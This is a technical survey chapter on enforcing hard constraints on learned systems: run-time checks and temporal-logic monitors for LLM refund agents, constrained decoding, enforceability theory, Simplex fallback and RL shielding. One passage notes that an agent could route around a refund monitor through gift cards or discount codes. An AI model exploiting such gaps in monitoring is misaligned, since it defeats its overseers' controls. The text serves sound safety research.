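The verdicts also depend on modelling choices outside the network. In the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS, the pilot can respond to an instruction with any of several accelerations. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the tools prove that the aircraft stays clear if the pilot always picks the middle option, but find a near-collision if the pilot always picks the worst. For a pendulum controller, three tools proved the specification assuming that the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output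 in between. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as responding continuously, and the same controller then fails the specification.

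## The view that each input and output should be checked at run time

No current verifier can prove that a large language model following a shop's refund policy will never overpay, but a small program can check any one proposed refund exactly by comparing it with the price. Supporters of run-time checking would therefore leave the model unverified and put such a program between it and the payment system. The check works the same way whether the amount came from a neural network, a language model or an employee.

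Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011) that checking one trace is usually far easier than proving that every possible trace is permitted, and requires no model of the system.

A run-time check can also stay in place when the model changes, whereas a proof about a network's weights no longer applies once someone retrains it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, tested this with customer-service agents. Agents that had the rules only in their prompt correctly blocked 94% of forbidden tasks with one language model and 45% with a weaker one. With an automatic checker on their tool calls, they blocked 98% with either model.

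### Checking inputs

The simplest input checks test types and ranges. For example, the price must be a number between $0 and $1,000, and the purchase date must fall within the last year. These checks are exact, and they can enforce the precondition of a proof about the network. A theorem of the form $P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$ covers only inputs that satisfy $P$. If the shop rejects every other request before it reaches the network, the theorem covers every refund the network decides. However, range checks can't catch a false entry that is within range, such as $600 for a $60 kettle.

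Some inputs pass every range check but look nothing like the training data, such as a request to return 100 identical kettles bought on 100 different days. One common test is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that the networks can make similar predictions on an unfamiliar input, so the test misses it. They conclude that such methods provide neither strict nor probabilistic guarantees. The shop can reasonably use such a test to decide which requests a human should review, but it can't rely on the test to guarantee a hard constraint.

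### Checking outputs

An output check usually starts with a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the type of each. Arithmetic limits such as the price cap come next. If an output fails, the program can reject it or replace it with the nearest permitted value, which mathematicians call *projection*:

$$\Pi_C(y) = \arg\min_{z \in C} |z - y|.$$

For the price cap, the permitted set $C$ is the interval from 0 to the price $p$, and the projection is $\min(\max(y, 0), p)$. The result respects the cap whatever $y$ was. But if the model malfunctions and proposes a refund of $6,000 for a $60 kettle that the customer has no right to return, projection turns this into a full refund of $60, while rejection would have exposed the fault. Projection also makes little sense for some fields, such as payment method, where no permitted value is "nearest" to a forbidden one.

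With a language model, the program can apply the constraint while the model is still writing. The model produces text in small pieces, or tokens, and at each step assigns a probability $p_t(v)$ to every possible next token $v$. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that a grammar rules out and rescales the rest. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the formula

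$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{\sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)},$$

where $V_t$ is the set of tokens that the grammar allows next. Suppose the grammar requires a digit, and the model gives 90% to the beginning of "I can't refund this", 6% to "5" and 4% to "2". After masking, "5" has 60% and "2" has 40%. The output will be a well-formed number, and the shop will pay a refund that the model was about to decline. (A better schema would include a field for refusals.)

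Masking guarantees only that the text so far could still become a valid output, so a model that hits its length limit partway through leaves an invalid one. In the tests in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026), only one decoding method always produced valid JSON (a common format for structured data) with all three models. The choice of grammar also matters. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that a grammar built from each task's own schema did better than the general JSON grammar, which did better than no grammar. One of the 100 reference answers in that test set was a copy of the schema, which is valid JSON but not an answer.

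Constraining the output to a grammar does not make its content correct. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that richer constraints can block some more errors, but a valid database query can still be the wrong query. In *STAGE* (2026), a grammar improved the structure of a small model's output but not the accuracy of the values. Training the model for the task raised value accuracy by 22 points, and adding the grammar to the trained model lowered it by two points. Field names can also affect the values, because the model writes each name before its value and the value depends on the text before it.

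Evaluations can miss such errors too. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores form and content separately, which is better than scoring form alone. But a function call gets full marks for content if it names the right function and fills in the required parameters, even if it would refund the wrong amount.

An output can pass its run-time checks and still be wrong. If a shop's model refunds $40 for a kettle that was reported damaged but arrived intact, the output satisfies both the schema and the price cap. Catching the error would require a rule that determines the correct refund, and a program could apply that rule without the model. Output checks are therefore most useful where a limit is easy to state but the best decision within it is hard to specify.

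### From a formula to a monitor

The identity rule needs a check with memory. In runtime verification, a *monitor* reads the trace event by event and gives a verdict after each one. Write $r$ for a refund and $c$ for a successful identity check. In temporal logic the rule is

$$\neg r\ \mathsf{U}\ c,$$

or "no refund until a check". To build the monitor, one separates what the formula demands of the current event from what it demands of the rest of the trace:

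$$\neg r\ \mathsf{U}\ c\ \equiv\ c\ \vee\ \big(\neg r \wedge \mathsf{X}(\neg r\ \mathsf{U}\ c)\big).$$

Here $\mathsf{X}$ means "from the next event on". If the current event is a check, the formula is true whatever follows. If it is a refund, the formula is false whatever follows. Any other event leaves the same formula for the rest of the trace to satisfy. The monitor therefore needs only three states:

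| State | Verdict | After a check | After a refund | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | not yet known | Cleared | Breached | Waiting |
| Cleared | satisfied | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Breached | violated | Breached | Breached | Breached |

In one conversation, the system greets the customer, looks up the order, checks the customer's identity and pays the refund. The verdicts after each step are "not yet known", "not yet known", "satisfied" and "satisfied". In another, the system greets the customer, pays the refund and then checks the customer's identity. The verdicts are "not yet known", "violated" and "violated", because the late check can't undo the violation.

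This monitor behaves the same with or without the liveness part of "until", because it stays in the waiting state when a customer leaves without a check or a refund.

Bauer and colleagues define the verdict as "violated" if no possible continuation satisfies the formula, "satisfied" if every continuation does, and "not yet known" otherwise. Their construction gives the smallest possible deterministic monitor, which reports each verdict at the earliest event that determines it. On a standard collection of practical specifications, nearly every monitor had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

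A program can also skip the table and rewrite the formula after each event, as in the derivation above. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) proves this technique correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A verified checker can therefore be used with an unverified model. Xiao and colleagues mention a practical weakness in this technique. The program may not immediately detect that the remaining formula has become impossible to satisfy, and may then report a violation late.

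A small change to the rule can change which verdicts the monitor can report. If every refund needs its own check, the monitor returns to the waiting state after each permitted refund. It can never report "satisfied", because a later refund could still break the rule. A shop that always follows the rule will get "not yet known" indefinitely, but the monitor can still catch violations.

### Rules that a monitor can never settle

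Now consider "every complaint is eventually answered", or

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{complaint} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\ \text{answer}),$$

where $\mathsf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathsf{F}$ "eventually". As with "the shop eventually pays every valid refund", the verdict is always "not yet known", so there is no point in running the monitor.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a formula *monitorable* if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. All safety properties are monitorable. Some other formulas are not, although monitoring them can still give a verdict on some traces. An example is the requirement that an auditor visit either on day 2 or infinitely often. A visit on day 2 satisfies the requirement, but if the auditor doesn't come that day, no later observation can lead to a verdict.

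Monitorability also doesn't guarantee that a monitor can detect violations. "The shop eventually answers this complaint" is monitorable because an answer would confirm it, but no monitor can ever report a violation. Checking a hard constraint requires detecting violations, so the constraint has to be a safety property.

A 14-day deadline achieves this for complaints, as it does for refunds. The monitor starts a timer for each complaint and reports a violation as soon as 14 days pass without an answer.

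### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Reporting a violation is less useful than preventing one. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that if a mechanism watches a system's steps and can only halt it, every policy the mechanism can enforce is a safety property.

He argues that the mechanism observes only one run, so the policy must judge each run on its own. The mechanism must stop any run that is currently unacceptable, even if later steps might have corrected the problem, because it can't predict whether the system will take those steps. It must also stop a bad run after finitely many steps. Together these conditions define a safety property. The identity rule qualifies, provided that the monitor observes each refund before the money leaves.

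However, some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the system. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the system halts, so halting can't prevent a violation. (If the limit is measured in the system's own steps instead of seconds, halting works.) The 14-day deadline has the same problem, since a monitor that shuts down the shop on day 13 leaves the complaint unanswered.

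*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating events that the mechanism can prevent from events that it can only observe. Halting can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a preventable event. The mechanism can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking the login, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because that violation happens when the clock ticks, which it cannot prevent. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a policy language for operating systems that builds in this distinction by allowing enforcement only for policies whose violations the system can intercept.

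To enforce a deadline, the monitor must be able to cause actions as well as block them. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) labels each event in a specification by whether the enforcer can observe, suppress or cause it. The rule "Any use of personal data follows the user's consent" has the same form as the identity rule and needs only suppression. For the erasure of data, a system can let the enforcer trigger the deletion. Similarly, the shop could let its monitor pay any valid refund still outstanding on day 14. This approach is less convincing for complaints, because an automatic reply would satisfy the formula without necessarily addressing the complaint.

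Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that monitors that suppress and insert actions can enforce more than safety properties. Suppose a policy requires an entry in the accounts after every refund. A trace that ends just after a refund is unacceptable, but the next event can correct it, so a monitor that could only halt the system would have to block every refund. An editing monitor can hold the refund back and release it, together with the entry, only once the system produces that entry.

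Ligatti and colleagues require that the monitor's output always obey the policy and that behaviour which already obeys it pass through unchanged. Without the second requirement, a monitor that blocked everything would count as a success. Editing monitors can meet both requirements for policies under which every acceptable endless run keeps returning to a point where the run so far obeys the policy. Overlapping complaints can break this condition. If complaint 2 arrives before answer 1, complaint 3 before answer 2, and so on, the shop answers every complaint but always has one open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release what it is holding.

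Holding actions back also fails when the system needs a response from outside. If a monitor holds back an email, for example, no reply will come. Delaying some actions also changes their effect. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) sets out rules for an enforcer that can delay events as well as suppress or insert them. The enforcer may not insert an event while the output already complies, and it can't take back anything it has released.

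All these results assume that the monitor sees every relevant action and that the system can't tamper with it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the specification must include them all. An agent that can't issue a refund might be able to issue a gift card, a discount code or a free replacement, and a monitor on the refund tool would miss all three. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) adds that the world can change without leaving an event in the trace. For example, a thief might take over the customer's account just after the identity check.

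### Constraints that compare several runs

Read as "similar requests get the same answer", the fairness rule compares pairs of runs:

$$\forall x, x':\ \mathrm{similar}(x, x') \Rightarrow f(x) = f(x').$$

Suppose a shop refuses a refund to a 62-year-old who bought a kettle 31 days ago. The shop has treated this customer equally if it refuses everybody after 30 days, but not if it allows customers under 30 an extra week. The trace is identical in both cases, so a monitor with access to only this trace can't distinguish them. Schneider makes the same point about leaks of secret information. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Bollig notes that researchers have developed monitors for such *hyperproperties*, which relate several traces to one another.

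The shop could keep a record of past decisions and compare each new request with it. If two similar customers get different answers, the pair proves a violation, and the monitor can block the later decision before it takes effect. But the pair doesn't show which decision was wrong, and the record contains no evidence about customers who never applied.

If the decision rule is software, the shop can also rerun it on altered copies of the request. Trying every age from 18 to 100 takes 83 runs and, if the rule is deterministic, shows whether age would have changed the answer for this customer. With a language model that samples its output at random, a different answer might be due to chance rather than age.

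A third option is to enforce a stricter rule that concerns only one run, which, as Schneider observes, is how mechanisms against information leaks work. The shop could withhold customers' ages from the model, so that it would receive identical inputs for two requests that differ only in age. But the model then couldn't use age for legitimate purposes, such as deciding whether someone may buy alcohol, and purchase history may still roughly indicate a customer's age.

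To check for equal approval rates, the shop could treat each month's record as one trace and require the rates for younger and older customers to differ by at most five percentage points at the end of the month. A monitor can easily calculate this difference. But if it is too large on the last day, the only way to prevent a violation may be to decide the remaining requests by the customers' ages, which breaks the rule that similar requests get the same answer.

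### Handing over to a trusted controller

Blocking a refund usually does little immediate harm, but a moving car still needs steering and braking commands when a check rejects the controller's output. Engineers therefore often pair a learned controller with a simpler, verified one and a monitor that switches between them, a design called the Simplex architecture. The learned controller can be as complicated as they like, because the safety proof covers only the monitor, the backup and the conditions for switching.

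The monitor has to switch early enough. Könighofer and colleagues note that conventional enforcement steps in only when the trace is about to violate the specification, which may be too late for a learning system. Consider a car travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, with a monitor that runs every $\tau$ seconds. It can leave the learned controller in charge for another interval only if the backup could still stop the car after the worst thing the learned controller might do, which is to accelerate at the maximum rate $a$:

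$$d\ >\ v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the braking distance at deceleration $b$. At 20 metres per second, with $\tau = 0.1$, $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, the right-hand side is about 43 metres. A monitor that triggered only when the obstacle was 10 metres away would correctly detect the danger, but too late for braking to prevent a collision.

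The calculation depends on the environment model. If a wet road halves the braking deceleration, the car needs about 84 metres, and a monitor that assumes a dry road will switch too late. Könighofer and colleagues describe a design by Fulton and Platzer that partly addresses this problem. The learner must choose actions that a verified strategy allows until the environment visibly departs from the proof's assumptions. After that, the learner may choose actions that no proof covers. An extension guides the system back towards states that the model describes, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

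The backup must also work from every state in which it might take over, and the monitor must finish its calculation before the next decision is due. Switching back and forth between two controllers can be dangerous even if each is safe alone. Perkins and Barto, also covered in the survey, avoid this by letting the agent learn only how to switch between control laws that are safe to use in any order.

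Handing a difficult refund to a human is also a fallback, and it too must happen early enough to work. If the refund is due in two days and the human has a three-day backlog, the handover comes too late. A shield extends the braking calculation to learning agents with many possible actions. It uses a model of the environment to work out which actions still leave a safe way to continue.

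## Shielding: restricting a learning agent to actions shown to be safe

A hot-water tank holds 100 liters. A controller opens and closes its inlet valve and, to limit wear, must keep each setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters a second, while users draw between 0 and 1 liters a second. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 liters.

Suppose the controller opens the valve at 96 liters, which breaks no rule. If the water comes in at full speed and nobody draws any, the tank holds 98 liters a second later. Either option then breaks a rule, because keeping the valve open takes the level to 100 and closing it violates the three-second rule.

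A monitor that checks each action against the rules would have let the valve open, so preventing the violation requires looking ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield that does this for the tank. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds at 2 liters a second could then raise the level to 100. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank that holds only 3.

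Within those limits, a learning agent can look for the way to run the heater that uses the least energy. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but nobody has specified how.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. To improve, it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it doesn't yet know. It can therefore learn from a penalty for overflowing the tank only after the tank has overflowed. A shield restricts the agent to actions shown to be safe, starting with its first step.

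A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Several standard learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen, passes it on to the environment if it is safe, and replaces it if it is not. A post-shield also works with a policy that no longer learns, and the agent doesn't have to be designed for it.

During training, however, a post-shield can lead the agent to credit a reward to the wrong action. If the agent proposes opening the valve at 95 liters and the shield keeps it closed, the reward that follows comes from keeping it closed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider what to record for the blocked proposal. If the agent records a penalty, it learns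 to avoid the action, but its final policy may still propose it. If it records the reward it received, training does not discourage it from proposing the action again. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

### The safety game

Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a drone delivering packages on a grid to explain how to compute a shield. In the part they work through, the drone can fly north or east, and a southwest wind can turn either move into a diagonal one. From cell 3A, flying north leads to 3B or 4B, and flying east leads to 4A or 4B. To complete the example, we add a building that fills column 5 from row A to row D, with clear sky above it.

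The method ignores how likely a gust is and treats the wind as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome for the drone. This turns the problem into a two-player game, which an algorithm solves backwards:

1. Mark the unsafe cells, here 5A to 5D.
2. Mark every cell from which, whatever the drone does, the wind can push it into a marked cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. In each unmarked cell, allow only the actions whose every possible outcome is another unmarked cell.

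The first round adds 4A, 4B and 4C, because flying east from them hits the building, and so does flying north if there is a gust. It doesn't add 4D, because flying north from there leads to 4E or 5E, which are both clear. The second round adds 3A and 3B. From 3B, for example, flying east leads to 4B or 4C, and flying north may lead to 4C. The third round adds 2A, and the fourth adds nothing.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
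|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | north or east | north or east | north or east | north | building |
| C | north or east | north or east | north | lost (round 1) | building |
| B | north or east | north | lost (round 2) | lost (round 1) | building |
| A | north | lost (round 3) | lost (round 2) | lost (round 1) | building |

Cell 2A is three columns away from the building, but a drone that flies north from there and meets a gust each time passes through 3B and 4C and hits 5D. (If the drone could also fly west, it might escape from some of the lost cells.)

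In symbols, let $U$ be the set of unsafe states and $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$. The algorithm computes

$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{s : \forall a,\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \cap D_k \neq \emptyset\}$$

until $D_k$ stops growing. The states outside it form the *winning region* $W$, and the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ exactly when $\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W$. Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, because otherwise the algorithm would have marked it. Since every allowed action leads back into $W$, a system that starts in $W$ stays there. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

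For a rule that depends on past events, such as the three-second rule, the designer pairs each state of the environment with a state of a monitor and solves the game on the pairs. The water tank game has 602 states.

### What this shield guarantees

If the system starts in $W$, no violation occurs during training or afterwards, whatever the agent has learned. This holds as long as the shield observes the state correctly and the model includes every transition that can happen. The model doesn't need probabilities. It may include transitions that never happen, though these can make the shield block more actions than necessary.

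Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, given its model. For every blocked action, some environment consistent with the model exists in which that action creates a chance of violation that no later choice can remove. The real environment may be a different one, so the shield may block an action that would have been safe.

If the environment does something the model rules out, the guarantee lapses entirely. The construction treats this as a win for the agent, so the shield allows every action from then on.

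### Allowing a small risk

Treating the environment as an opponent is sometimes too pessimistic to be useful. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors, which fail rarely but sometimes with catastrophic results. A model in which sensors never fail is too optimistic, but if they could fail at any time, the agent has almost no permitted actions.

A *probabilistic shield* uses a Markov decision process instead, which is a model of the environment as states, actions and the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving between states. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps of state $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For any other state, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

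$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum is the risk if the agent takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a chosen limit $\varepsilon$.

If each of the drone's moves has a 10% chance of meeting a gust, the best action from 4C is to fly north, which hits the building with probability 0.1. The lowest achievable risk of a crash is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ from 4B and 0.271 from 4A. It is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.028$ from 3A and 0.001 from 2A, where a crash requires three gusts in a row. The safety game treats all of these cells as lost. A probabilistic shield with a 5% limit lets a drone in 2A or 3A continue north, but no action in 4A meets the limit.

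The calculation looks only $h$ steps ahead because even a tiny risk per step becomes a near-certainty over unlimited time. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the length of the mission or the expected battery life as the horizon $h$. A horizon that is too short can make the shield useless. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) test this with an agent that chooses between a safe road and one that gives more reward but can end in an unsafe state, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With horizons of 100 steps or more, the figure was 0.0%.

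Looking further ahead can also reduce the agent's reward. In another of their tests, an agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well. Raising the horizon from 6 steps to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

For example, a drone might make a four-step flight. At each step, it can take a detour with no crash risk or a shortcut with an independent 8% crash risk. The operator wants a crash probability of at most 10% for the whole flight.

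At the first step, the shield calculates the risk of the shortcut on the assumption that the drone takes only detours afterwards. The result is 8%, so it allows the shortcut. If the drone survives, the same calculation at the second step again gives 8%, and so on. A drone that takes every shortcut crashes with probability

$$1 - 0.92^4 \approx 0.28.$$

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but prefer to judge each action by future risk alone. They argue that a shield that accounts for past risks tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and that it blocks actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. A drone that has survived three shortcuts does face only an 8% risk from the fourth. But an operator who has promised that at most one flight in ten will crash needs a limit on the risk over a whole flight, which this shield doesn't provide.

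Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how far risk can exceed such a limit under a one-step shield. This shield blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a fixed amount. They compared it with a zero-risk shield and a new shield that limits total risk. The results below are for agents trained only to earn reward. Each shielded entry gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

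| Task | Limit on total risk | Risk with no shield | Zero-risk shield | One-step shield | New shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% allowed | 47.9%, all allowed | 1.0%, 79.2% allowed |
| Corridor with a pit | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2.0% allowed | 0%, 2.0% allowed | 10.0%, 20.2% allowed |
| Corridor with a pit | 20% | 12.5% | 0%, 2.0% allowed | 12.5%, 73.5% allowed | 12.5%, 96.8% allowed |
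| Drone delivery | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% allowed | 24.0%, all allowed | 20.0%, 65.6% allowed |

In the power-management task, where the goal is to serve as many requests as possible before a device's battery runs out, the one-step shield blocked nothing. In the corridor with a 10% limit, it blocked as much as the zero-risk shield. The new shield kept to the limit every time. Its advantage over the zero-risk shield was large in the corridor but only two percentage points in power management.

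Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can have every desirable property. For example, suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the total risk of death may not exceed 50%. An agent that would take the fatal exit in only one room, whichever room it is, dies with probability 50%, which is acceptable. An agent that would take the fatal exit in both rooms is certain to die.

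When an agent in room 1 chooses the fatal exit, whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in room 2, which the shield can't observe. A shield that allows the fatal exit in both rooms lets the deadly policy through, but one that blocks it in either room interferes with an acceptable policy. A similar example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. With a limit of zero, a shield can be safe without blocking any safe policy.

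### Keeping a budget of risk

The new shield in the table starts by allowing only the safest actions and adds the agent's choices one at a time. Before each addition, it calculates the total risk of the riskiest policy the enlarged shield would allow, and it rejects the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. In the coin example, the shield would permanently allow the fatal exit in the room where an agent first chose it and would never allow it in the other room. The order of additions matters because an early one of little value can use up so much of the allowed risk that a later one is rejected.

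Heck and colleagues also describe an online version that starts with no data and updates itself between episodes. It must not update during an episode, because it could then allow the fatal exit in whichever room the coin had sent the agent to, and the agent would die either way.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent an explicit budget. Each state comes with a number $q$, the highest probability of violation that the agent may still run from there. When the agent takes action $a$, it also assigns a budget $\alpha(s')$ to each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

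$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q, \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$, and it equals 1 if $s'$ is unsafe. The agent therefore can't exceed its risk budget, or leave itself with a budget too small for even the safest behaviour.

On the four-step flight, the drone starts with a risk budget of 0.10. If it takes the first shortcut and survives, its budget $b$ for the rest of the flight must satisfy $0.08 \times 1 + 0.92\,b \le 0.10$, so $b$ is at most about 0.022. A second shortcut needs 0.08, so the shield doesn't allow the drone to take one with certainty. The drone may still choose at random between the shortcut and the detour, taking the shortcut with a probability of about 27%, which would bring its total risk to the 10% limit.

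Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the limit during and after training, and that the best policy under the shield earns almost as much as the best safe policy, with a gap that shrinks as $\beta$ becomes more accurate. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers shields that use only the path so far and the proposed choice. An agent with a budget must also give the shield, before the coin toss, the amount of risk it assigns to each room.

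### When the probabilities are unknown

All these calculations use the transition probabilities, which designers usually have to estimate. Suppose an action has led to no crashes in 100 trials. The estimated risk is zero, so a shield that uses this estimate with a 1% risk limit allows the action. But a standard 95% confidence interval for the true risk extends to 3.6%, well above the limit. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the upper end falls to 0.37%.

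Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields on such intervals. The model contains a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible probability distributions for each state and action, and an imaginary adversary picks the worst one. For every state that isn't already unsafe, the lowest achievable risk becomes

$$\beta(s) = \min_a\ \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

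and the agent has to keep to its budget under the worst distribution too. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy that the shield allows keeps the total risk within the limit.

The guarantee therefore involves two probabilities: the limit on violations, and the confidence that all the intervals are correct at once, which the experiments set at 95%. Being confident in all the intervals at once requires wider intervals than the one in the crash example, and more data to narrow them. Data alone also can't prove that a transition never happens, so the designer has to know which transitions are possible or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

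The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required safety level. The robust shields met it whenever they could be built. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed. With more samples, the rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

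The measured safety rates are a rough check because they come from 15 evaluation episodes at a time and three random seeds. The proof is much stronger evidence, but it requires samples that cover every state and action that matters for safety, including the dangerous ones. The researchers collected these samples in a simulator, and few operators would want to collect the dangerous ones on a real system.

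### Learning the model during training

Brorholt and colleagues try to avoid collecting data separately. Their agent starts with the possible transitions but not their probabilities. As the agent trains, the system records what happens and computes new probability intervals and a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

A cautious early shield blocks whatever the agent hasn't tried, so the agent never collects the data needed to show that those actions are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have the agent pick a random action from the full set, including blocked ones, on 5% of its steps, which means there is no hard guarantee of safety during training.

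Each configuration ran 100 times. Near the gravity well, the final policy of an unshielded agent was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, the policy was unsafe in about 4%, close to the 4.5% for a shield that used the true probabilities. However, the agent with the adaptive shield earned a reward of 8.3, compared with 19.9 for the shield with the true probabilities and 30.4 for no shield.

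The result was worse in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit was 5% at each step. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent settles early on a mediocre route. Repeated visits make the estimates on that route precise, while the wide intervals elsewhere make other routes look dangerous, so the shield keeps the agent on the same route. An *optimistic* shield, which assumes the best values in each interval, lets the agent explore more.

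### When the agent cannot see the whole state

A drone may not be able to see another drone behind a building. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) handles this by tracking the set of all states consistent with the observations so far. The shield allows an action only if it can still guarantee safety from the new set, whatever the agent observes next. This requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

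Carr and colleagues tested a standard learning algorithm on six grid tasks, such as evading a faster robot. They also tried switching the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. The table gives the number of violations across 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
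| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

So a trained agent was still far from safe without a shield. An agent trained behind a shield gets no practice in acting without it, which probably explains the poor result when the shield was switched off suddenly. The gradual version is impressive, but it still had five violations of a hard constraint, which allows none.

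Carr and colleagues suggest that removing the shield could make the trained network easier to analyse with a verifier. If a verifier proves that the network picks only allowed actions throughout some region of states, the shield needs to run only outside that region.

An agent can avoid every bad state and still never reach its goal. A robot can stay safe by sitting in a corner forever, or by entering a dead end from which it can't reach the exit. Carr and colleagues therefore also block moves into dead ends. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action then eventually reaches the goal, but it may take a very long time. In the task with the faster robot, an agent choosing randomly among the allowed actions reached the exit in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without the shield.

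### Effects on learning

A shield that never changes forms, together with the environment, another Markov decision process. An algorithm that converges on such processes therefore still converges, and it finds the best policy that the shield permits. If the shield has a memory, the agent needs access to it. In the tank example, the agent has to know how long the valve has been in its current position.

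This argument fails if the shield keeps changing. In tests by Brorholt and colleagues, rewards dropped in several environments when the agent received its first new shield, then recovered as the agent adapted. More frequent updates sometimes made results worse. In a task where an ant has to get around a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 reduced the average reward from 5.3 to −10.7 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%.

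A shield can speed up learning by keeping the agent out of failures that end an episode early. In one maze of traps, Carr and colleagues found that an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one survived for an average of 47 steps and reached the exit. Könighofer and colleagues report a similar benefit for a delivery drone that must avoid a second drone, which their model treats as if it were trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded agent never crashed and learned the task in much less time than the unshielded agent, though both eventually earned similar rewards.

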